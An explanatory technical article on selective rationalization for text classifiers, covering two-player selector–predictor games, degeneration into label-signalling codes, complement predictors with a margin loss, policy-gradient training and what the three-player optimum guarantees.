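# Complement predictors and three-player games in selective rationalization

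## Rationales, and how a two-player selection game goes wrong

Selective rationalization is a way of building text classifiers that show which words they used. An ordinary neural network labels a review "positive" without giving the reader a way to check what the label is based on. Selective rationalization uses two networks. The selector, which most papers call the "generator", takes the full text and picks out a few words, called the rationale. The predictor receives only those words and predicts the label from them.

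The design is attractive because the predictor never receives words outside the rationale, so they cannot have influenced its output. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property certification of exclusion. The guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector reads the whole text and nothing in the design shows why it picked the words it did.

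### The two-player game

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the game. For each word of a text the selector outputs a probability of keeping it. A random draw from these probabilities gives the mask z, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per word. Words marked 1 go to the predictor and words marked 0 become blanks. Training then lowers a single cost for both networks:

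cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ · Σ zᵢ + λ₂ · Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the number of selected words, which is penalized to keep the rationale short. The third is the number of switches between selected and unselected words, which penalizes a four-word phrase less than four scattered words. The experimenter sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Training does not use human-marked rationales.

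A mask of zeros and ones is hard to train because a small change in a probability usually leaves the mask unchanged. Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling a few masks for each text, computing the loss for each, and shifting the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. Apart from the two penalties, the selector learns only from how well the predictor did with the words it received.

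*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) still uses the same pair of networks, but replaces the sampling trick with the newer straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which makes the prediction with the hard zero-or-one mask but computes the training signal as if the mask were continuous. It also replaces the per-word penalty with a squared penalty that pulls the rationale towards a target share of the text, about 10% for film reviews. Dai and Goebel describe the training as a chicken-and-egg problem, since the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible selections to become good.

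Early results were good. Lei and colleagues tested the game on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. In about 1,000 of these reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence covers. When the selector chose 14% of the words, 96.3% of the selection fell inside sentences about appearance. An attention-based network reached 80.6% and a simple linear classifier 38.3%, both with 13% of the words selected. But this score measures only whether the selected words are on topic, so it is not affected by evidence the selector leaves out.

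### Three conditions for a rationale

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, set down what a good rationale should satisfy, and one of their conditions concerns exactly that left-behind evidence. It needs a measure of how much a piece of text reveals about the label. Conditional entropy, H(Y|R), is the uncertainty about the label Y that remains, on average, once the rationale R is known:

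H(Y|R) = −Σ p(r, y) · log₂ p(y|r)

where the sum runs over all rationales r and labels y. If half of all reviews are positive, the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty; a rationale that always settles it leaves 0 bits, and one that never allows better than a 90% guess leaves about 0.47.

Write X for the full text and Rᶜ for the complement, the text that remains when the rationale is blanked out. The first condition is sufficiency, which requires the rationale to predict the label as well as the full text does:

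p(Y|R) = p(Y|X)

The second is comprehensiveness. The complement must predict the label worse than the rationale does, by at least a margin h:

H(Y|Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y|R) + h

Compactness, the third, limits the rationale to s words and to c switches between selected and unselected text:

Σ zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

Without compactness, the other two conditions would be of little use, because the full text is trivially sufficient and leaves an empty complement. All three conditions are still in use. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) evaluates two techniques on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and one technique optimizes its masks for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness together.

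The two-player game trains for only two of these. Training for accuracy lowers H(Y|R), which encourages sufficiency, and the penalties encourage compactness. No term in the loss depends on what the complement contains.

### Degeneration

Yu and colleagues give a toy example of what can follow. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the full text always determines which is right. The selector infers the label from the text, then selects the first word if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1.

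One of their negative beer reviews opens with "really cloudy" and goes on to compare the beer to swamp water; its rationale is "really". A positive review praises a "huge tan head" and ends with "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass); its rationale is "lacing". Neither word indicates whether the review is positive or negative. The predictor can still infer the label from the selected word's position, because blanking the other words leaves it in its original place.

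Now check the conditions.

- Sufficiency holds. The position of the word fixes the label with certainty, just as the full text does, so H(Y|R) = 0.
- Compactness holds about as well as it can, with one word and one switch.
- Comprehensiveness fails. The swamp water and the huge tan head are still in the complement, so H(Y|Rᶜ) is 0 as well, and 0 ≥ 0 + h is false for any positive h.

In degeneration, the selector and predictor settle on a code in which uninformative words or their positions signal the label. Conditional entropy does not distinguish such a code from evidence, because it reflects everything that R reveals about Y, including what the choice of words reveals. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the selector keeps a single comma for one label and a single full stop for the other. An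 empty rationale can also signal a class, provided that every other class gets some words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can favour such codes. Suppose that the input determines the label, that there are at least as many input features (words or pixels) as classes, and that the penalty grows with every feature selected. Then the best solution to the joint training problem selects at most one feature per example. The argument generalises the toy case, in which the selector does the classifying and its choice of feature transmits the class. The length penalty, which is there to keep rationales readable, therefore favours the code, because a four-word phrase that is real evidence for the label incurs a larger penalty than a one-word signal that predicts equally well.

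The proof describes the optimum, which training may not reach, but Jethani and colleagues show the failure occurring with images. They trained L2X, an existing method with a jointly trained selector and predictor, to classify handwritten digits from one selected pixel, and it reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness is not enough to distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have used the pixel's location.

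Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace how two networks arrive at a code that nobody designed to the selector's own sampling. Even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, an untrained selector may happen to keep them slightly more often in positive ones. A full stop then predicts "positive" among the selected texts. The predictor learns this pattern, training rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, and the correlation grows. In one beer review, which they say they hand-picked, the whole rationale was a full stop.

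Their main experiment supports the first half of this account better than the second. They trained a selector on sparsity alone, so that it kept a more or less random 10% of each review, and trained a predictor on the resulting fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that they held little sentiment, although they were also unlike anything in that predictor's training data. The first predictor's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the experiment shows that a predictor will overfit to meaningless patterns if it gets nothing better. It does not show a code forming, because that requires the selector to respond to the predictor, and this selector never trained on labels and so had no label to transmit.

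Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in models after full joint training. They discarded the words and trained a new classifier to recover each model's decision from the mask alone. For the model of Lei and colleagues, the classifier recovered the decision 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of the time on news articles in four classes (chance is 25%). On a third dataset, Evidence Inference, it did no better than chance. Some of this signal may not come from a code, since evidence for different labels can appear in different places. A method that trains its selector and predictor separately also left some signal in the mask, though less on the film reviews (54.2%) and the news (35.4%). Jacovi and Goldberg add that recovering the decision from the mask does not prove that the predictor uses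 the information in the mask.

### The colour words

Yu and colleagues' example from real text is less tidy than the toy example but more instructive. They cut beer reviews down to the passages about appearance, counted ratings above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as positive, and trained the two-player model with a penalty on any rationale that had more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words.

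The model tended to select colours. For the positive review with the huge tan head, the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin by describing the colour, so a colour word is nearly always available. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one.

| Model | Accuracy on development set |
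|---|---|
| Classifier reading the full text | 82.3% |
| Two-player model | 76.4% |
| Model with a third player | 80.4% |

With a third player, the rationale for the same review became "huge tan" and "thick lacing", which is much closer to what a person would choose. Accuracy also recovered by about two thirds of what had been lost.

The evidence that the colours act as a code is indirect. Drinkers may actually prefer some colours, and the two-player model's rationale for the swamp-water review included "really cloudy" as well as "yellow", so the selector was still picking some real evidence. But the drop in accuracy suggests that the colours worked better on the training reviews than on new ones, as an arbitrary split of the vocabulary would. Yu and colleagues designed this experiment to expose the problem, and they accept that the two-player method works well in many applications.

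In the toy case the code predicts perfectly, so accuracy does not reveal the problem. Here accuracy gave some sign of it, but only because the code generalized badly. The precision score from the early beer experiments would have missed the problem entirely, because a colour word lies inside a sentence about appearance and so counts as a correct selection.

### Two faults with one symptom

A rationale can also fail comprehensiveness without degeneration. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) addresses this problem in the moderation of online comments, where the goal is for a model to highlight personal attacks. Suppose a comment contains "moron" at the start and "jerk" at the end, and either word is enough to classify it. A length penalty encourages the selector to keep only one. The rationale "moron" is then sufficient, compact and real evidence of an attack,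 but it is incomplete. A moderator sees only part of what was wrong with the comment, and its writer, if shown the rationale as the reason for its removal, could conclude that "jerk" was acceptable.

In entropy terms, redundant evidence looks just like the toy case, because the rationale and the complement both determine the label and the margin h is missing. The harm is different, since a code shows the reader no evidence and may lead them to mistake a meaningless word for the reason, while redundant evidence shows them a true reason without revealing that there were others. The complement predicts the label well in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which fault is present.

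Telling them apart requires showing the rationale to a reader who has not learned the code. This reader could be a person or a separate predictor like the one Jethani and colleagues use for evaluation, which trains on randomly masked inputs and so does not learn a particular selector's signals. Such a reader could infer the label from "moron" but not from "really".

Interlocking, another training problem, is easy to confuse with degeneration. The predictor overfits to what the selector chose early on, say the second-best sentence in a review. It then makes larger errors on the best sentence, only because it has never seen it, so the selector keeps choosing the second-best one. Unlike in degeneration, the two players share no code, and the selected sentence may be real, though weaker, evidence. Papers disagree on whether adding a third player that reads the complement helps. Brinner and Zarrieß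 (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, credit it with addressing interlocking, while *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* lists the three-player game among the methods that cannot.

Researchers have tried two kinds of third player to keep the selector from encoding the label in its choice of text or leaving out evidence. Carton and colleagues and Yu and colleagues independently developed the complement predictor, a model that predicts the label from the unselected text. The class-wise game of Chang and colleagues adds a rival selector that selects text that supports the wrong class.

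## The complement predictor and the margin loss

The complement predictor is a third model that predicts the label from the unselected text. It adds a term to the two-player loss that penalizes the selector when this prediction is too good. In 2025, Brinner and Zarrieß built on the version in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*.

### One mask, two inputs

The game begins as before, with the selector drawing a mask z for the full text X. The mask now produces two texts:

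Rᵢ = zᵢ · Xᵢ and Rᶜᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) · Xᵢ

Multiplying a word by 1 leaves it in place and multiplying it by 0 blanks it. For part of the beer review with the tan head, a mask that selects "huge tan" works out like this:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a | huge | tan | head | that | gradually | collapses |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rationale | · | huge | tan | · | · | · | · |
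| Complement | a | · | · | head | that | gradually | collapses |

Every word goes to either the rationale or the complement and keeps its original position. The predictor receives the rationale, the complement predictor receives the complement, and each outputs a probability for every label. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, all three players are bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions.

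The complement predictor is needed only during training, because its output is used only in the selector's loss. The finished classifier consists of the selector and the predictor, as in the two-player game.

### The predictors' losses

Both predictors train on cross-entropy. For a single text this is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. It is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Averaged over the training texts, the two losses are:

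L_rat = average of −ln p̂(Y|R)

L_comp = average of −ln p̂ᶜ(Y|Rᶜ)

The hats distinguish the networks' estimates from the true probabilities. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

These losses approximate the conditional entropies in the comprehensiveness condition. Computing H(Y|R) directly would require the true probability of each label given every possible rationale, which is unknown for real text. But a predictor's average cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y|R), and an ideal predictor reaches it. Training a network to predict the label from R therefore gives an estimate that starts too high and falls toward H(Y|R) as the network improves. The same holds for the complement.

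The formulas in the published paper differ from these only by a slip of notation. They put a minus sign before each cross-entropy and then minimize the result, which would train both predictors to be wrong. An early draft, *A Game-Theoretic and Introspective Framework for Interpreting Neural Predictions* (2019), uses positive entropies in the selector's objective.

### The selector's objective

The selector minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

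L_sel = L_rat + λ_gap · L_gap + λ_len · L_len + λ_cont · L_cont

L_rat is the predictor's loss, and the other three are:

L_gap = max(L_rat − L_comp + h, 0)

L_len = max(Σ zᵢ − s, 0)

L_cont = max(Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| − c, 0)

The gap term restates the comprehensiveness condition as a penalty. It is zero when the complement loss exceeds the rationale loss by at least the margin h, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Similarly, L_len and L_cont penalize rationales that exceed the compactness limits of s words and c switches. Setting λ_gap to zero removes the complement predictor's influence and leaves a two-player game.

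The paper uses the symbol L_c for both the complement loss and the continuity penalty. It also prints the continuity penalty with the maximum inside the sum, so that each switch is compared with c separately. A switch never counts for more than 1, so that version would be zero for any c of 1 or more. The version above applies the limit to the total, which matches the compactness condition.

A hinge is a function of the form max(x, 0), which is flat up to a threshold and rises after it. The length penalty of Lei and colleagues has no flat part, so it penalizes a 15-word rationale more than a 10-word one. A hinge with a budget of 20 words penalizes neither, and gives a 23-word rationale a penalty of 3. This matters for degeneration because the proof by Jethani and colleagues that joint training favours one-feature codes assumes a penalty that grows with every selected feature. Under a hinge,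 a one-word code and a four-word phrase of real evidence both receive no penalty if they fit the budget. The hinge therefore removes a reason to prefer the code, but only the gap term penalizes it.

### A worked example

Suppose that half the reviews are positive, the rationale loss is 0.30, the complement loss is 0.45 and the margin is 0.25. The complement does predict worse than the rationale, but only by 0.15, so the selector pays for the missing 0.10:

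max(0.30 − 0.45 + 0.25, 0) = 0.10

If the selector moves more of the evidence into the rationale, the complement predictor's loss rises. The table fixes the rationale loss at 0.30 and lists the correct-label probability that corresponds to each complement loss.

| Complement loss | Probability of correct label | Gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 74% | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 64% | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 58% | 0 |
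| 0.69 | 50% | 0 |

When the complement predictor's loss is 0.69, it is guessing, and the penalty is zero. But with a margin h of 0.25, the penalty is already zero at a loss of 0.55, where the complement still contains a little information about the label. A larger h would allow less of that information to remain.

The margin h is only useful up to a limit. A complement predictor that ignores the text and always predicts 50/50 has a loss of 0.69 on balanced classes, so a well-trained one will not do worse on average. If the rationale loss is 0.30, the largest gap the selector can achieve between the two losses is therefore 0.39. With h at 0.50, the penalty could not reach zero until the rationale loss fell.

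The gap term also penalizes the two faults that the two-player loss ignores. In the toy code, where the first or last word signals the label, the rationale loss and the complement loss are both 0, so the penalty is the full margin h. A selector that puts the real evidence in the rationale keeps the rationale loss at 0 and raises the complement loss, and it incurs no penalty if the evidence fits the budget. In the comment with "moron" at one end and "jerk" at the other, selecting only "moron" leaves "jerk" in the complement, which is enough to predict the label, so the penalty is again h. Selecting both insults removes the penalty.

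### Who works with whom

The selector and the predictor cooperate, because both lower their own loss by lowering L_rat. The selector and the complement predictor compete over L_comp. Training the complement predictor lowers it, while training the selector raises it until the margin is met. The predictor and the complement predictor do not interact directly, because they receive different texts and neither one's loss includes the other's output.

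L_rat appears twice in the selector's objective, once alone and once inside the gap term, so while the margin is unmet, the rationale loss has a weight of 1 + λ_gap and the complement loss has a weight of −λ_gap. Once the margin is met, the weights become 1 and 0, and the selector's objective is again that of the two-player game. The selector can meet the margin by improving the rationale, by making the complement less predictive, or by moving a predictive word from the complement to the rationale, which usually does both.

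Accuracy and complement control therefore conflict less than the word "adversary" suggests. Carton and colleagues point out that, in their version, adding words to a rationale almost never hurts accuracy, and the complement term competes with the length penalty instead. In the hinge version, this competition begins only when the rationale has used up its length budget. If the budget is 20 words and the evidence takes up 30, the selector must incur either the length penalty or the complement penalty, and the weights λ_gap and λ_len determine which.

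### Why a margin

Minimizing L_rat − λ · L_comp would be simpler, and would reward the selector for every increase in the complement loss. Yu and colleagues say only that they chose the margin "for practical considerations", but the way cross-entropy is calculated suggests possible reasons.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A complement predictor that gives the correct label a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that text, almost seven times the loss from guessing. The simpler objective would therefore reward the selector more for leaving misleading words in the complement than for leaving no words that bear on the label. With λ = 1, a change that raised the complement loss by 2 would improve the objective even if it made the rationale worse and raised the rationale loss by 1.

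Such gains would also be temporary. A complement predictor that has had time to adapt will not stay confidently wrong, since it can always predict 50/50. The selector would be training to exploit errors that exist only because the complement predictor has not yet adapted. With the margin, the selector gains nothing from raising L_comp beyond L_rat + h, and after that point only the accuracy and compactness terms influence it.

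Other designs use a different stopping point. Brinner and Zarrieß penalize the probability of the correct class given the complement only where it exceeds a fixed threshold, because they consider a small value good enough. Carton and colleagues pull the complement predictor's output towards its output for a fully blanked text. Both targets concern the complement alone, whereas the margin loss compares the complement's loss with the rationale's. If a rationale is so poor that its loss is 0.60, a complement at chance still leaves a penalty of 0.60 − 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.16. Only a better rationale can reduce this penalty, because the complement has no predictive information left to remove.

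The value of h can therefore matter a good deal, and it is not obvious how to choose it. Yu and colleagues tuned all their settings for predictive accuracy on held-out development texts, without looking at human-marked rationales. This keeps the comparison with human rationales fair, but it also means they chose settings that made the predictor accurate rather than ones that left the complement free of evidence.

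### Training with sampled masks

The two predictors train by ordinary gradient descent. The selector learns from sampled masks, as in the two-player game, by a method from reinforcement learning called policy gradient. The derivation in Lei and colleagues is short. Let θ stand for the selector's parameters and p(z|x) for the probability that it draws mask z for text x. The average cost over all masks changes with θ as follows:

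∂/∂θ Σ p(z|x) · cost(z) = Σ cost(z) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ = E[cost(z) · ∂ log p(z|x)/∂θ]

The sums run over all possible masks, far too many to list. The last expression is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so we can estimate it from a few draws. No step requires the derivative of the cost with respect to the mask.

A single word shows the effect. Suppose the selector keeps it with probability 0.3, independently of the other words, and that training maximizes a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. When the draw keeps the word, the update raises the score behind that probability by 0.7 times the reward. When the draw drops the word, the update lowers the score by 0.3 times the reward. Keeping happens 30% of the time and dropping 70%, so the average update is

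0.3 · 0.7 · r_keep − 0.7 · 0.3 · r_drop = 0.21 · (r_keep − r_drop)

A word becomes more likely to be in the rationale if keeping it brings a higher average reward than dropping it. Each update is noisy because the reward also depends on every other word in the mask. Still, Carton and colleagues found that sampling one mask per text in each pass through the data was enough.

Since the reward multiplies the update, a very large loss on one text would produce a very large step. Yu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the negative losses with accuracies, which lie between 0 and 1. Writing A_rat and A_comp for the accuracies of the predictor and the complement predictor, the reward becomes:

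reward = A_rat − λ_gap · max(A_comp − A_rat + h, 0) − λ_len · L_len − λ_cont · L_cont

Accuracy would be useless as a loss for the predictors because it jumps between right and wrong and has no helpful derivative, but policy gradient does not need to differentiate it. Using accuracy also changes the unit of the margin, so an h of 0.25 now means a gap of 25 percentage points in accuracy instead of 0.25 nats.

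If training computes the reward text by text, each accuracy is either 0 or 1 and there are only four outcomes. With λ_gap = 1, h = 0.25 and a rationale inside its budget, they are:

| Predictor | Complement predictor | Gap penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.25 | −1.25 |

The drawback of a bounded reward is that it is coarse. In a two-class task, a complement predictor that assigns the correct label a probability of 51% counts as right, just like one that assigns it 99%. A selector that lowers this probability from 99% to 51% has removed most of the evidence from the complement but gets no reward for doing so.

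*A Game-Theoretic and Introspective Framework for Interpreting Neural Predictions* describes a procedure that updates the players in turn. The predictor and the complement predictor each take a step to lower their own cross-entropy while the selector stays fixed. Then the selector takes a step while both predictors stay fixed. The draft also lists an exploration rate of 0.05. In reinforcement learning, exploration means making some choices that the current policy does not favour. Without it, a selector that had nearly stopped keeping a certain word would rarely be trained on the effect of keeping it.

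The theory, including a theorem about the selector's optimum, assumes that both predictors are optimal for every selection. Their losses then equal the conditional entropies, and a high complement loss means that the evidence is missing from the complement. When the predictors are only partly trained, a high complement loss may only mean that the complement predictor has not yet learned to use the evidence there. Similarly, a low rationale loss may only mean that the rationale predictor has adapted to the current selection, which is how interlocking starts.

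### Pretraining in three steps

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls models with hard zero-or-one selection "notoriously hard to train", and Yu and colleagues' experiment on AskUbuntu illustrates the difficulty. AskUbuntu is a collection of questions about the Ubuntu operating system, and the task is to find the questions most relevant to a given one. Yu and colleagues treated the task as classifying pairs of questions as related or unrelated. The selector picks words from both questions, then one predictor classifies the pair from the selected words and the other from the unselected words.

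Training all three players from scratch worked poorly here, so they split it up:

1. Train a classifier on the full text.
2. Use this classifier, frozen, as both the predictor and the complement predictor, and train only the selector.
3. Unfreeze everything and train the three players together.

They tentatively attribute the improvement to a mismatch between training and use. During training the selector samples, so a word with a keep probability of 0.2 enters the rationale one time in five. In use, the selector keeps a word only if its probability is above 0.5. In the first few epochs (passes through the training data), nearly every word is below 0.5. If every word in a 100-word question has a probability of 0.2, the selector keeps about 20 words in training and none in use.

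The development score is computed the second way, so it stays flat during these epochs. The predictor may meanwhile be overfitting to the sampled fragments, but early stopping can't prevent this because it is triggered by a fall in the development score. Pretraining gives the selector time to push some probabilities above 0.5 before the predictors start to adapt to it.

With this remedy, the best development score on AskUbuntu often came only a few epochs into the third step, and stopping there may have left the selector undertrained. Yu and colleagues give this as one reason the complements on this dataset were still fairly predictive. Another is that the questions contain more informative words than the selector can easily include.

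Freezing the predictor probably helps prevent a code between the selector and the predictor, a benefit they do not mention. A code needs a predictor that learns what the selector's signals stand for, and a frozen classifier trained on full texts learns nothing from the selector. Figures in the 2019 draft fit this reading, if its pretraining on beer reviews followed the same steps. They come from a selector that receives a predicted label as extra input, which makes a code easy to form. Without a complement predictor, the pretrained selector covered 70.5% of the human-marked words and the predictor was 77.5% accurate. Joint training then raised accuracy to 87.5% while coverage fell to 59.6%, as one would expect if the two players had begun to develop a code. Without pretraining, accuracy was almost the same (87.4%) but coverage was only 30.6%. With a complement predictor, pretraining made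 little difference to coverage, which was 79.4% with it and 78.2% without it.

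## What the three-player optimum guarantees about left-out evidence

Suppose these training difficulties disappeared and the three players reached the best solution of their game. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that any sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection is a global optimum of the selector's objective. The theorem is true, but it allows more evidence to stay in the complement than the word "comprehensive" suggests, and it may not apply under a tight length budget.

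### The theorem and its proof

The selector's loss, L_sel, is the sum of L_rat and the weighted gap, length and continuity penalties. The proof establishes the lowest value of each of the four terms and the conditions a selection must meet to reach it.

The first step replaces the two predictors' losses with entropies. For a true distribution P and a prediction Q, cross-entropy splits into two parts, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) spells out:

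cross-entropy(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The KL divergence measures how far Q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. An ideal predictor makes it zero, which leaves the conditional entropies:

L_rat = H(Y|R) and L_comp = H(Y|Rᶜ)

Yu and colleagues mistakenly write both entropies with a minus sign, as they do in their loss formulas. They also call entropy an upper bound on cross-entropy, when it is a lower bound. Their argument works once the signs are corrected.

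The second step gives L_rat a floor. The selector computes the rationale from the text, so the rationale cannot contain information about the label that the text lacks:

H(Y|R) ≥ H(Y|X)

H(Y|R) exceeds H(Y|X) by the average KL divergence between p(Y|X) and p(Y|R). This difference is zero exactly when the two distributions agree, which is the sufficiency condition. H(Y|X) is a lower bound only because the selector does not receive the correct label as input. *Don't be fooled* (2023) deals with explanation methods that compute their scores from both the text and the label. Such a selector could signal the label even where the text leaves it uncertain, and H(Y|R) could then fall below H(Y|X).

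The other three terms are hinge functions, so they are never negative. With ideal predictors, the gap term is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the length and continuity terms are both zero exactly when it is compact.

Adding the four lower bounds gives L_sel ≥ H(Y|X). A selection that meets all three conditions attains every bound, so its loss is exactly H(Y|X), the minimum.

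The same argument also gives a converse that Yu and colleagues do not state. If at least one selection meets all three conditions and the three weights are positive, then every global optimum meets all three conditions. The lowest possible loss is then H(Y|X), and any selection that reaches it must have every term at its floor, because no term can go below its floor to offset an excess elsewhere.

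If no selection meets all the conditions, the lowest loss is above H(Y|X) and the theorem does not apply. The optimum then trades the conditions off against each other, and the weights determine which condition is not met.

### What the proof takes for granted

Assuming that a suitable selection exists is a stronger assumption than it looks, because sufficiency requires equal probabilities, not just equal accuracy. In a long review, many phrases may each shift the probability of a positive label a little. Then only something close to the full text is sufficient, and that exceeds the length budget. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, raise a similar problem for a related game, where many classification tasks have no perfect strategy once the selection has a size limit. They also object that the game of Yu and colleagues has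 no information bounds, and they use a counterexample with pictures of fish and fruit to show how hard such bounds are to get.

The proof also assumes predictors of unlimited capacity, trained on enough text to learn the true probabilities. If the predictor is weak, L_rat is too high and the selector incurs a gap penalty it shouldn't. If the complement predictor is weak, which is also a problem in practice, L_comp is too high and the selector avoids a penalty it should incur. With a rationale loss of 0.1 bits, a margin of 0.3, and a complement that leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the correct penalty is 0.2. If the complement predictor only gets its loss down to 0.6, the penalty is zero and the evidence it missed stays in the complement.

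Finally, the theorem describes the global optimum, but training moves in small steps and may stop elsewhere. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proves that the two-player loss is concave in the selector's probabilities when the predictor is ideal for each selector. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average over possible selections, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so it follows a straight line as those probabilities change. With the best predictor at each point, the loss is the lowest of many such lines, which together form a curve that bulges upward. The curve's low points are at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at the wrong end.

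The paper illustrates the trap with a text of two sentences. The selector and predictor each have a loss of 1 if both settle on the better sentence and 2 if both settle on the worse one. Once both have settled on the worse sentence, the loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so neither switches.

With a third player, the selector's objective may be neither concave nor convex while the margin is unmet. The complement loss is concave for the same reason as the rationale loss, but the objective subtracts it, which makes its contribution convex. The proof that two players can get stuck does not directly apply to three, but three players are not guaranteed to reach the optimum either.

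### Slack in the margin

Grant all three assumptions. The amount of evidence that may remain in the complement still depends on h. Before anyone reads the text, the label has an uncertainty of H(Y) bits, and comprehensiveness requires at least H(Y|R) + h bits of it to survive a reading of the complement. The complement may therefore contain up to

H(Y) − H(Y|R) − h

bits of information about the label. With balanced classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the rationale settles the label perfectly and h is 0.3, the complement may contain 0.7 bits, which is most of what there is to know.

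This lets a reader of the complement guess the label with high accuracy. If the remaining 0.3 bits of uncertainty are spread evenly over the reviews, the reader can be right about 95% of the time. If the complement instead determines the label in 70% of reviews and gives no information about it in the other 30%, the reader is right 85% of the time.

In the concentrated case, a global optimum can also use codes. A selector might put all the evidence into the rationale in 30% of the reviews and use the first-word, last-word code in the rest. Its rationale always determines the label. If the gaps left by the selected words do not reveal the label, its complement is uninformative in 30% of the reviews, so H(Y|Rᶜ) is 0.3. If the evidence also fits the budget in that 30%, all three conditions hold and, by the theorem, this selector is a global optimum, although it is degenerate on most texts. Yu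 and colleagues write that the lower bound on H(Y|Rᶜ) rules out the degeneration cases, which is true of a selector that uses a code on every text but not of one that mixes code and evidence.

Raising h to the largest margin any selection can reach, H(Y) − H(Y|X), forces the complement to contain no information about the label. But H(Y|X) is unknown for real text, and if h is even slightly above the attainable margin, no selection qualifies and the theorem no longer applies. A cautiously low h keeps the theorem applicable but allows the complement to contain some information about the label.

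Another definition of left-out evidence sets a target for each text separately. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary if averaging over their possible values brings a model's prediction within a tolerance ε of its average baseline. Under such a definition, uninformative complements in some texts cannot compensate for informative ones in others. This definition concerns a given model's prediction, whereas the conditions of Yu and colleagues concern the labels in the data.

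### Redundant clues and a tight budget

The budget matters most when a text repeats its evidence. In one example, each review has three clues and half the reviews are positive. Each clue points to the correct label 80% of the time, and the clues err independently. The selector maximizes the accuracy-based reward, with accuracies averaged over all reviews, λ_gap = 1 and h = 0.3.

One clue gives 80% accuracy, and adding a second does not help. The two clues are both right in 64% of reviews and both wrong in 4%. They disagree in the other 32%, where a guess is right half the time, so the total is 64% + 16% = 80%. With three clues, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6% of reviews.

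Now let the budget allow only one clue. If a selector always shows the first clue, the rationale gives 80% accuracy, and the two clues in the complement also give 80%. The accuracy gap is zero, so the penalty is the full 0.3. A selector that uses a punctuation code reads all three clues, works out the majority, and shows a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. Its rationale gives 89.6%, and so does the complement, which still contains all three clues, so the penalty is again 0.3. The code scores 0.096 higher whatever the value of λ_gap, because both selectors incur the same penalty.

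The fixed clue looks even worse when measured in entropy. One clue leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label, while the two clues in its complement leave only 0.54, so the selector's penalty is h plus 0.18. The comma or full stop conveys only the majority and leaves 0.48 bits. The three clues in its complement also show whether the vote was unanimous and leave 0.41, so the code's penalty is h plus less than 0.1.

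A selector can do better than the code by working out the majority label and showing a randomly chosen clue that agrees with it. Predictions from its rationale are 89.6% accurate, the same as with the code. But when the clues split two to one, the remaining two clues point to different labels and the complement predictor has to guess, so complement accuracy falls to 75.2%.

| Selection | Rationale accuracy | Complement accuracy | Gap penalty | Reward |
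|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed clue | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Punctuation code | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.300 | 0.596 |
| One clue that matches the majority | 89.6% | 75.2% | 0.156 | 0.740 |
| Two clues that match the majority | 89.6% | 60.8% | 0.012 | 0.884 |
| All three clues | 89.6% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.896 |

So complement control does some good even with a one-clue budget. It makes the majority-matching clue score higher than the punctuation code, whereas the two would otherwise tie. But this lead shrinks from 0.144 to about 0.01 if training computes the reward review by review, as in the four-outcome table. Even the winning selector leaves out every clue against its decision.

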